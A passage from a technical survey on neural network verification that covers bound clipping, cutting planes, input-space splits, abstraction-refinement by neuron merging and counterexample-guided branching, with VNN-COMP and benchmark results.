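where x1 lies in [−1, 2], x2 lies in [−2, 1] and the network's output is ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). Both neurons are uncertain at first, and z2 can be as high as 5. In the case z1 ≤ 0, relaxed clipping lowers the upper bound on z2 to about −2.7 and complete clipping lowers it to −3. Once the first neuron is inactive, the second must be too, so the verifier does not have to split it. The output is then 0, which proves the required property, that it is never negative, for this case. (The property is false in the other case. At x1 = 2, x2 = 1 the output is −1.)

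### Why clipping cannot lose a violation

Let x′ be a real violation in the current box. The linear lower bound on the margin is valid throughout the box, so at x′ it is at most the real margin, which is zero or negative. Therefore x′ satisfies the constraint. If the constraint comes from a neuron split instead, every input in that case of the split satisfies it, for the reason given above.

Relaxed clipping computes limits that hold for all inputs satisfying the constraint, so x′ stays in the box. In complete clipping, the added term is zero or negative at x′ for any β ≥ 0, so the new neuron bound holds at x′ even if the multipliers are far from optimal. Both halves of a split can inherit the constraint because it was valid on the larger box. If clipping leaves no inputs, the case contained no violation.

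As with DeepSRGR, the new ranges may be wrong for inputs that the verifier has already ruled out. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic.

### Measured effect on time and subproblems

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The next table shows the total time and the number of subproblems examined for three benchmarks on which the search splits input ranges. The lsnc benchmark concerns neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks for use in computer systems. In these tests, the verifier applies relaxed clipping after each split.

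| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 115 s, 142.3 million | 98 s, 66.4 million | 84 s, 5.3 million |
| ACAS Xu | 281 s, 7.2 million | 150 s, 2.6 million | 169 s, 1.5 million |
| nn4sys | 1,581 s, 4.4 million | 1,166 s, 2.3 million | 2,846 s, 2.1 million |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on lsnc but reduced the time by only 27%, so each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it removed more than half of the subproblems but nearly doubled the time. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks.

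All versions proved 40 properties on lsnc and 194 on nn4sys. On ACAS Xu, clipping raised the number proved from 138 to 139. Almost all of the time saved there came from two problems. Complete clipping solved one in 6.9 seconds, while α,β-CROWN timed out, and solved the other in 3.6 seconds, compared with 19.2 for α,β-CROWN. On the rest, every version averaged about one second.

Clipping made a much bigger difference on problems about the stability of a drone controller, where the verifier has to cover a large range of physical states instead of a small ball around one input. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish the first of these problems within three days. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

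The next table covers benchmarks where the search splits neurons, starting from β-CROWN. It gives the share of properties proved, the average time and the average number of subproblems. The last column is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 66.7%, 29.4 s, 30,950 | 73.3%, 28.2 s, 20,191 | 96.7% |
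| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 5.3 s, 12,621 | 45.5%, 1.4 s, 1,037 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0%, 8.3 s, 7,256 | 49.0%, 7.5 s, 4,951 | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 8.2 s, 1,536 | 63.0%, 6.6 s, 153 | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5%, 8.7 s, 831 | 70.0%, 9.5 s, 188 | 78.5% |
| Vision transformer | 59.0%, 22.0 s, 150 | 61.0%, 10.8 s, 85 | 100% |

Each method's average includes only the properties it proved, so the clipping column contains some harder ones. The number of proved properties rose only modestly compared with the drop in subproblems. On CIFAR-100, clipping cut the number of subproblems by 90% but the time by only 19%, which suggests that work that doesn't depend on the number of subproblems, such as computing the first bounds, now takes up much of the time. On most of these benchmarks, the gap to the upper limit is still large.

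These networks have too many uncertain neurons to clip them all quickly. The verifier ranks them by the height of the upper line at the kink and by how strongly a neuron's error affects the final bound, then applies complete clipping to the top few in each layer. In a separate test, CIFAR-100 problems took 24.3 seconds on average when the verifier clipped the top 20 neurons in each layer. Clipping every neuron reduced the number of subproblems further, from 640 to 521, but increased the average time to 36.5 seconds. On lsnc, however, clipping every neuron was fastest.

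Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi, an LP solver, on the same small problems during the search on one ACAS Xu property. Gurobi took 2.50 seconds to solve them exactly, while complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds with an average error of 0.00085 in the bounds. Gurobi still took 2.08 seconds when stopped after one step, and its average error rose to 0.4. The paper gives these as times per call, but it reports 30 million calls, which would take over two years at 2.5 seconds each, so the times are presumably for batches. The comparison strongly favours clipping for millions of tiny LPs with five inputs, but it is weak evidence about DeepSRGR's LPs, each of which encodes the whole network.

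### Compared with DeepSRGR

On the example network, Clip-and-Verify and DeepSRGR compute the same box, the same range for x3 and the same final bound. In general, DeepSRGR's LPs contain the triangle relaxation of every uncertain neuron and the assumed violation, which together imply the linear bound that Clip-and-Verify uses. If both methods start from the same neuron ranges, a single round of DeepSRGR therefore can't give a wider box than Clip-and-Verify, and it may give a narrower one.

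Relaxed clipping in Clip-and-Verify evaluates one short formula instead of solving two LPs per pixel in every round, as DeepSRGR does. The resulting ranges are looser, but the method can compute them millions of times.

On the problem with margin 1.5 + x1 − p − q, back-substitution gives the constant bound −0.5, so clipping removes nothing. DeepSRGR gets stuck there too, but Clip-and-Verify can split a neuron and continue. Being able to continue when tightening fails probably matters more than the speed of either tightening step, since extra rounds rarely made DeepSRGR's failed proofs succeed.

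Nobody seems to have compared the two experimentally. Zhou and colleagues don't cite DeepSRGR or INVPROP. One predecessor they name is a 2020 method by Bak and colleagues that uses a single output inequality to shrink a zonotope.

### Cutting planes from finished cases

Clipping uses constraints from the case at hand. BICCOS, by Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, carries information from one finished case to all the others. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any violation must then have at least one of them active. In the MILP encoding, where a = 1 means active and a = 0 inactive, this becomes

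a1 + a3 ≥ 1.

An inequality like this is called a cutting plane, or cut. The verifier can use it even when a1 and a3 have fractional values, so it may tighten the bounds in cases where the search has split neither neuron. Planet expresses the same conclusion as a clause that forbids a combination of states, but it gives the clause to its SAT solver, not to the bound computation.

The cut may exclude real behavior of the network, since some inputs may well make both neurons inactive. Like DeepSRGR's ranges, it is still sound because those inputs cannot violate the property.

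A proof after ten splits gives a cut with ten variables, which excludes very little. BICCOS therefore scores how much each split contributed to the proof and tries to drop the unimportant ones. If the proof still succeeds with neuron 3 inactive and neuron 1 unrestricted, the cut shrinks to a3 ≥ 1, which makes neuron 3 active everywhere else. BICCOS also builds many shallow search trees before the main search begins to collect cuts.

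An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a MILP solver. These cuts help on small networks, but on large ones the solver may not return any before time runs out. The tests of Clip-and-Verify included GCP-CROWN and BICCOS on the same hardware. On oval22, β-CROWN proved 66.7% of the properties, while GCP-CROWN and BICCOS both proved 83.3%, and BICCOS took half as long as GCP-CROWN. BICCOS improved less on β-CROWN on the larger networks, proving 60.5% instead of 59.5% on CIFAR-100 and 69.0% instead of 67.5% on TinyImageNet.

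Clipping combined with cuts proved 90.0% on oval22, 65.5% on CIFAR-100 and 72.0% on TinyImageNet, the best result in the comparison on each.

### Splitting the inputs along a slanted line

Halving input ranges has a weakness that Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, demonstrate on the network

x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1),

with both inputs in [0, 1]. It computes the larger of the two inputs, so its output never exceeds 1. The ReLU changes state along the diagonal x1 = x2, and however often the verifier halves the ranges, some box still contains the diagonal near the corner (1, 1). For a square box of side s at that corner, the upper bound is 1 + s/2, which is always above 1. The search would never end. (It would end quickly if the property allowed some slack. For a limit of 1.01, six halvings of each side are enough at that corner.)

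Their tool, DCut, splits along the diagonal itself. On one side the output is x2 and on the other it is x1, so a single split completes the proof. β-CROWN could get the same result by splitting the neuron, but DCut makes such splits available to simpler tools that only work with boxes of inputs. It rotates the coordinates so that the dividing line is parallel to a side of the new box, then solves LPs with Gurobi to find how far the remaining inputs extend in each new direction. These LPs contain only the inputs and the splits made so far, so they are much smaller than DeepSRGR's.

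For a neuron in a deeper layer, DCut has only linear bounds on the neuron's input. It therefore creates up to three cases: the lower bound is positive, so the neuron is active; the upper bound is negative, so the neuron is inactive; or the bounds do not determine the neuron's state. Because of the last case, DCut may not terminate.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu benchmark. ReluVal, a 2018 tool that halves input ranges, is a weak baseline by now. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of the instances, and on one of them it finished with 64 proved subproblems, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the instances, which they attribute to the LP solver. Computing the new limits by clipping might remove much of this overhead, although nobody has reported trying it.

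### The competition and the solvers that remain

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP's 2021 round against 11 other tools, and Kern and colleagues credit it with every round since, up to 2025. The version that won in 2024 included BICCOS, and the 2025 winner included Clip-and-Verify. The competition measures complete tools, so a win doesn't show how much any single technique contributed. Tool developers can also choose between machines with and without a graphics processor, and they vote on the benchmarks. VNN-COMP scheduled its seventh round for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

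α,β-CROWN no longer needs an LP solver to bound the cases in its search, but solvers still have a place in and around the leading tools:

| Tool | Solver | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN on small fully connected networks | MILP | narrows the ranges of some neurons before the search |
| GCP-CROWN | MILP | supplies cutting planes |
| Hybrid MILP | MILP | encodes a few ReLUs exactly on problems that α,β-CROWN leaves open |
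| ERAN | LP and MILP | narrows neuron ranges and runs complete checks |
| DCut | LP | finds the limits of the inputs after a slanted split |
| BICCOS, Clip-and-Verify | none | |

The first row covers fully connected MNIST networks with 100 or 200 neurons per layer. On these, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget on the solver before starting branch and bound, because they found that tighter ranges helped more than additional splits.

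## Counterexample-guided methods: using one false violation to choose what to refine

Branching rules such as BaBSR choose the next neuron by estimating how much a split would improve the bound. A failed proof also provides more specific information, namely an input at which the approximation allows a violation. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses that input to decide what to tighten:

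1. Build a simpler model that over-approximates the network, and try to prove the property on the model. If this works, the property holds for the network too.
2. If it fails, take a violating input from the model and run the real network on it. If the network also violates the property there, the property is false.
3. Otherwise, find where the model and the network disagree on this input, refine the model there, and try the proof again.

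On the example network, DeepPoly's bound on the margin is lowest at (−1, −1), where it is −0.5 and the real margin is 0.5. The approximation has the correct value for y2 there but allows y1 to be 1, while the network gives 0. The whole error of 1 therefore comes from y1, and splitting that neuron completes the proof.

This network has only one uncertain neuron, so that was the only one to refine. In larger networks, many neurons contribute to the error at the false violation, and methods differ in how much of the error they attribute to each.

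### Merging neurons into a smaller network

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, simplify the network by merging neurons, then pass the smaller network to Marabou, a complete verifier that succeeded Reluplex. Their method takes a network with one output N(x) and a property of the form N(x) ≤ c. Adding a few neurons puts robustness in this form: one for each rival class t computes ReLU(y_t − y_c), and another sums the results. The sum is positive exactly when some rival scores higher than the correct class.

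The smaller network's output must never be lower than the original's, so if the smaller network's output is at most c for every input, the original's is too.

To guarantee this, the verifier has to classify each neuron as increasing, if raising its value raises the output, or decreasing, if raising its value lowers the output. Most neurons in a trained network have both effects, through different connections. The method therefore works back from the output and replaces each neuron with copies that have the same incoming weights but divide the outgoing connections between them, so that each copy has only one effect. Elboher and colleagues also separate positive from negative outgoing weights, which takes up to four copies per neuron. The enlarged network computes the same function as the original.

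Two neurons of the same type in the same layer can then be merged into one. Each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two original weights for increasing neurons and the smaller for decreasing neurons. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the original two. The previous layer's ReLU outputs are never negative, so a larger incoming weight can only raise the merged neuron's value, and the network's output therefore can't fall.

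One of their examples has three increasing neurons,

v1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2)
v2 = ReLU(4·x1 − x2)
v3 = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2),

with x1 and x2 at least 0. The outgoing weights of v1 and v2 add up to 8, and v3 has an outgoing weight of 4. The largest weight on x1 is 4 and the largest on x2 is −1, so merging all three gives the output 12·ReLU(4·x1 − x2).

Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer. It does not shrink the small network of Yang and colleagues, because y1 and y2 have different types: y1 helps the rival class and y2 helps the correct class.

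### Restoring a neuron

When Marabou returns a spurious counterexample, the method splits one original neuron from a merged neuron and recalculates the weights. For every input, the new output lies between the original network's output and the previous abstract network's, so the approximation stays sound. Restoring every neuron would produce a network equivalent to the original, so the loop always terminates, provided the underlying verifier does.

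To choose which neuron to restore, Elboher and colleagues run both networks on the counterexample. They score each original neuron by multiplying the difference between its value and the merged neuron's value by the largest difference between the two neurons' incoming weights. At the input (1, 0), v1, v2 and v3 have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. The scores are 3·3 = 9 for v1, 0 for v2 and 2·2 = 4 for v3, so the method restores v1, the neuron with the highest score.

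Restoring v2 would have been better. If v1 has outgoing weight a, restoring v1 lowers the abstract output at (1, 0) by 3a, while restoring v2 lowers it by 8 + 2a, which is more because a is less than 8. The score for v2 is 0 because its value equals the merged neuron's. The values match because both of the merged neuron's incoming weights come from v2, but these weights are too high for the other two neurons. Restoring one neuron may not remove the counterexample, even if it is well chosen.

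Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each and up to 1,200 after copying. Merging as far as possible and then restoring neurons was almost always faster than stopping once sample inputs showed the abstraction to be too coarse, contrary to what they had expected. The network on which Marabou finally settled a property had 268.8 nodes on average, only 13% fewer than the original's 310, and this average excludes runs that hit the 20-hour limit. They still report that merging made Marabou significantly faster in most cases.

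### Fewer copies and more careful merging

Liu and colleagues' tool NARv doesn't separate positive from negative outgoing weights, so it needs at most two copies of each neuron. It also uses the neurons' numerical ranges to remove some neurons entirely. For example, replacing an increasing neuron with a constant equal to its upper bound is sound. Undoing merges and removals in an arbitrary order can make the result unsound, so NARv uses a graph to record which steps depend on others and follows it during refinement.

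Liu and colleagues report that NARv cut verification time by up to 86.3% with Marabou and 78.0% with Planet, and that it was 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as Elboher and colleagues' tool.

*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) changes how the method chooses which neurons to merge and restore. Its tool, ARVerifier, gives priority to merging neurons whose ranges overlap, whose incoming weights are close and whose values are similar on a set of sample inputs. The samples come from a PGD attack, which puts them near the boundary between classes, and merging stops when the abstract network fails on one of them. ARVerifier also gives priority to merging in later layers, since an error in an early layer tends to grow on its way to the output. To choose a neuron to restore, it also uses the outgoing weights, which are not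 part of Elboher and colleagues' score.

The next table shows the number of problems solved and the average time per problem with α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier. The tests covered 186 ACAS Xu problems and 25 problems for each MNIST setting, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The MNIST networks have 256 neurons per hidden layer.

| Network | Radius | α,β-CROWN alone | With ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
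| ACAS Xu | various | 186 (7.9 s) | 186 (9.5 s) |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 25 (0.3 s) | 25 (3.3 s) |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.02 | 25 (1.3 s) | 25 (5.4 s) |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 19 (497 s) | 21 (421 s) |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.02 | 24 (77 s) | 25 (52 s) |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 12 (941 s) | 16 (838 s) |

Merging slowed α,β-CROWN on the easy problems but helped on the hard ones, and the total time fell by 11.6%. The total fell by 18.7% with Verinet, another complete verifier, and by 12.2% with Marabou.

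The abstract networks were not much smaller than the originals, because much of the merging only undoes the earlier copying. The six-layer MNIST network has 1,536 hidden neurons. At radius 0.02, its first abstract network had an average of 1,484 with ARVerifier, 1,684 with NARv, and 4,962 with the method of Elboher and colleagues.

The same experiments also give a more modest picture of NARv's speed. With Verinet underneath, NARv was 8.6 times as fast as the older tool on ACAS Xu, but slightly slower on the six-layer network at radius 0.02 (350 seconds against 315). ARVerifier took 21% less time in total than NARv. (The paper gives the improvement as 26.64%, which is the difference divided by ARVerifier's own time.)

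*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a construction that avoids copying by merging neurons with similar bounds and adding the resulting error to the next layer's biases as an interval. The next layer of the abstract network then contains every value that the original layer can produce, whether the neurons raise or lower the final output.

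### Reading the false violation from a linear bound

Merging methods get their counterexample from a complete verifier, which may take a long time to find one. In branch and bound, back-substitution already provides one. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses this counterexample to choose the next neuron to split. Li, Song and Li built their method, DRG-BaB, into α,β-CROWN.

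Back-substitution gives a bound of the form

margin ≥ w·x + b

over a box in which each input x_k lies between l_k and u_k. The right side is smallest when every term w_k·x_k is as small as possible. Its minimiser x* therefore has

x*_k = l_k if w_k ≥ 0, and x*_k = u_k if w_k < 0.

This requires only the sign of each coefficient, so a graphics processor can compute the minimisers for thousands of cases at once. In the example network, w = (0.5, 1.5). Both coefficients are positive, so x* = (−1, −1).

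Li and colleagues considered two other ways to get the point. An LP solver would find the exact minimum of the relaxation, but it runs on the CPU and would delay the rest of the search. A PGD attack is fast, but when it fails it returns an input that satisfies the property, which doesn't show where the relaxation is wrong.

The verifier runs the network on x*. If the margin there is zero or negative, it has found a real violation and stops. Otherwise it gives each uncertain neuron a score. Let A be the neuron's coefficient in the back-substituted margin and z* its input at x*. If A is negative, back-substitution used the upper line, and the score is

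|A| · (height of the upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)).

If A is positive, the score is zero. The verifier splits the neuron with the highest score. For y1 in the example, A is −1, z* is 0 and the upper line has height 1, so the score is 1.

When back-substitution replaces a neuron's output with a line, it lowers the bound at x* by that neuron's product, |A| times the distance between the line and the real output. Before any splits, the sum of these losses over all neurons, including those bounded by their lower lines, equals the real margin at x* minus the linear bound there. In the example, this difference is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, all of it from y1.

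### Why the score ignores lower lines

Ignoring the lower-line errors is reasonable because α,β-CROWN can already reduce them by adjusting the slopes. The neuron's range determines the upper line, so only a split or a narrower range can improve it.

For a network with one hidden layer, this argument is exact. Once the verifier has replaced the neurons with negative coefficients by their upper lines, the remaining margin is a convex function of the inputs, and the best lower slopes give its true minimum, so all the remaining looseness comes from the upper lines. This is not guaranteed for deeper networks, but the experiments support using the one-sided score there too. On the CIFAR-10 Base network, verification needed an average of 578 branches with the one-sided score and 43,855 with a version that includes lower-line errors, counting only problems that both versions solved. The one-sided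 score needed more branches on only one problem.

Li and colleagues motivate using x* with an example of two neurons that have equal weights and input ranges [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. At the false violation, their inputs are 8 and 0, and the upper line is too high by 1 for the first neuron and by 2 for the second. The second is therefore the better one to refine, although a rule based on range width would pick the first.

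In this example, however, a rule could choose correctly without a counterexample by comparing the heights of the upper lines at the kink, which are 1.8 for the wide neuron and 2 for the narrow one. The counterexample matters when, for instance, neurons with ranges [−4, 4] and [−3, 3] have inputs 4 and 0 at x*. The first neuron's upper line is higher at the kink, so the rule would choose that neuron, but the line is exact at 4, and the whole error comes from the second neuron.

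### Results against other branching rules

The experiments compare the new score with BaBSR and filtered smart branching on three CIFAR-10 networks and one convolutional MNIST network. Each cell lists the mean number of branches (median in brackets), the mean time, and the share of problems that timed out.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | Filtered smart branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s, 0% | 8 (0), 7.1 s, 0% | 6 (0), 10.3 s, 0% |
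| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s, 3% | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s, 4% | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s, 2% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52), 40.7 s, 5% | 48,757 (50), 29.4 s, 4% | 34,936 (32), 26.1 s, 3% |
| MNIST | 911 (0), 8.5 s, 1% | 996 (0), 9.6 s, 1% | 651 (0), 8.4 s, 1% |

DRG-BaB clearly beat BaBSR on the Deep and Base networks. On the Wide network, it was at least as fast on 93% of the problems, but its mean time was higher because a few problems led to very large searches. Most of the MNIST problems needed no branching, so the choice of neuron hardly mattered for them.

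Filtered smart branching had the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks and the lowest mean time on all but Deep. Li and colleagues treat it as a reference rather than a competitor, because its trial splits need more computation and memory for each choice. DRG-BaB had the lower median time on every network. DRG-BaB therefore seems better for typical problems, while filtered smart branching seems safer for hard ones, where the choice of neuron matters most.

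Two variants of the score help show what x* contributes. Measuring the error at the centre of the box instead of at x* raised the average number of branches from 52,884 to 79,847 on Wide, but only from 8 to 11 on Deep. A variant that uses the line's intercept, and so doesn't depend on a particular input, needed 96,097 branches on Wide and 11,385 on Deep. On Deep, then, measuring the error at an actual input mattered, but the false violation was hardly better than the centre.

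The coefficient A mattered more. When Li and colleagues replaced it with the real network's gradient at x*, the average on Deep rose to 310,939 branches. One reason is that an inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero, so a neuron can cause a large error in the relaxation and still score zero.

### Choosing time steps in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden values into the next step. A verifier can unroll it into an ordinary deep network with one layer per step, but an error in an early step affects every later step.

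Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split individual neurons when the first linear bounds fail to prove robustness. Their method picks an uncertain neuron at a particular step, creates one case for each sign of its input, and recomputes the bounds for all later steps. The proof succeeds if the new bounds prove robustness in every case.

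Their method ranks neurons with SHAP instead of using a false violation to select them. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating how much each value contributed to a network's output. Here the values are hidden neurons at each step, and the output is the score of the correct class. Their method then splits the five highest-ranked uncertain neurons in time order, because an early split tightens the bounds for more of the sequence.

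Splitting a ReLU at zero makes its linear encoding exact, but a tanh or sigmoid remains curved on both sides, so the best place to split it depends on the input range. For LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that control their memory with such functions, Lin and Hong choose the split that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines.

They tested each network on 50 inputs. For each input, they raised the radius in steps of 0.001 until the linear bounds failed to prove robustness, then tried refinement at that radius. The table shows how many of these failed proofs succeeded after refinement on CIFAR-10 images presented as sequences.

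| Steps | ReLU, 16 neurons | ReLU, 64 neurons | Tanh, 16 neurons | Tanh, 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 32 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| 12 | 16 of 47 | 26 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 24 | 16 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Refinement recovered fewer proofs on longer sequences, since a few splits remove a smaller share of the accumulated error. The same happened with sequences of pen strokes from MNIST digits. For LSTMs, refinement recovered 38 of 49 proofs with two steps and eight hidden neurons, its best result, and between 8 and 15 of 50 with seven steps.

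A recovered proof may mean only that the certified radius grew by 0.001. The starting bounds for ReLU are also weak, because they use parallel lines, as DeepZ does. Lin and Hong compared refinement only with no refinement, so the results don't show whether choosing by SHAP is better than choosing by width, or even at random. The DRG-BaB score would be a natural alternative, since it applies to the unrolled ReLU network unchanged.

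### A point or a whole region

Yang and colleagues describe DeepSRGR as similar in spirit to CEGAR. They used the whole spurious region to guide refinement because they considered a concrete counterexample difficult to construct in their setting. The closed formula for x* removes much of that difficulty. Finding x* takes one sign check per pixel and testing it takes one run of the network, whereas DeepSRGR can need thousands of LPs per round to compute the region's limits.

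The LPs limit where any violation by that rival could be, so DeepSRGR can tighten many neurons at once without splitting the problem into cases. A single false violation, by contrast, proves nothing about other inputs. It only suggests which neuron to split, and each split creates two subproblems.

For the same reason, an inaccurate point does less harm than an inaccurate region. DeepSRGR can miss a real violation if rounding errors make its region slightly too small. If rounding errors move x*, the verifier may split a less useful neuron and take longer, but its answer doesn't depend on which neuron it splits.

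A single point can mislead when false violations are spread over the box. In the network on which DeepSRGR got stuck, p = ReLU(x1 + x2), q = ReLU(x1 − x2) and the margin is 1.5 + x1 − p − q. The linear bound on the margin is −0.5 everywhere, so every input minimises it, and the formula returns (−1, −1) only because it uses the lower end of an input's range when that input's coefficient is zero. At (−1, −1), the upper line for p is exact and the one for q is too high by 1, so the verifier splits q.

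This removes the false violation at (−1, −1), but the bound remains −0.5 in both cases. The minimisers are now (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where all the error comes from p. Splitting p completes the proof with four cases, although nothing at the first point indicated that p mattered.

The point x* can also lie outside the case it should represent, because the formula minimises over the whole input box even when earlier splits allow only part of it. The relaxation error at x* may then be a poor guide to the remaining inputs.

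A verifier could use both kinds of guidance. Clip-and-Verify uses the inequality w·x + b ≤ 0 to shrink the box, and x* minimises w·x + b. The verifier could clip the box first and then use the minimiser over the smaller box to choose a neuron, which would at least move the point closer to the remaining inputs. Li and colleagues report no test of this combination.
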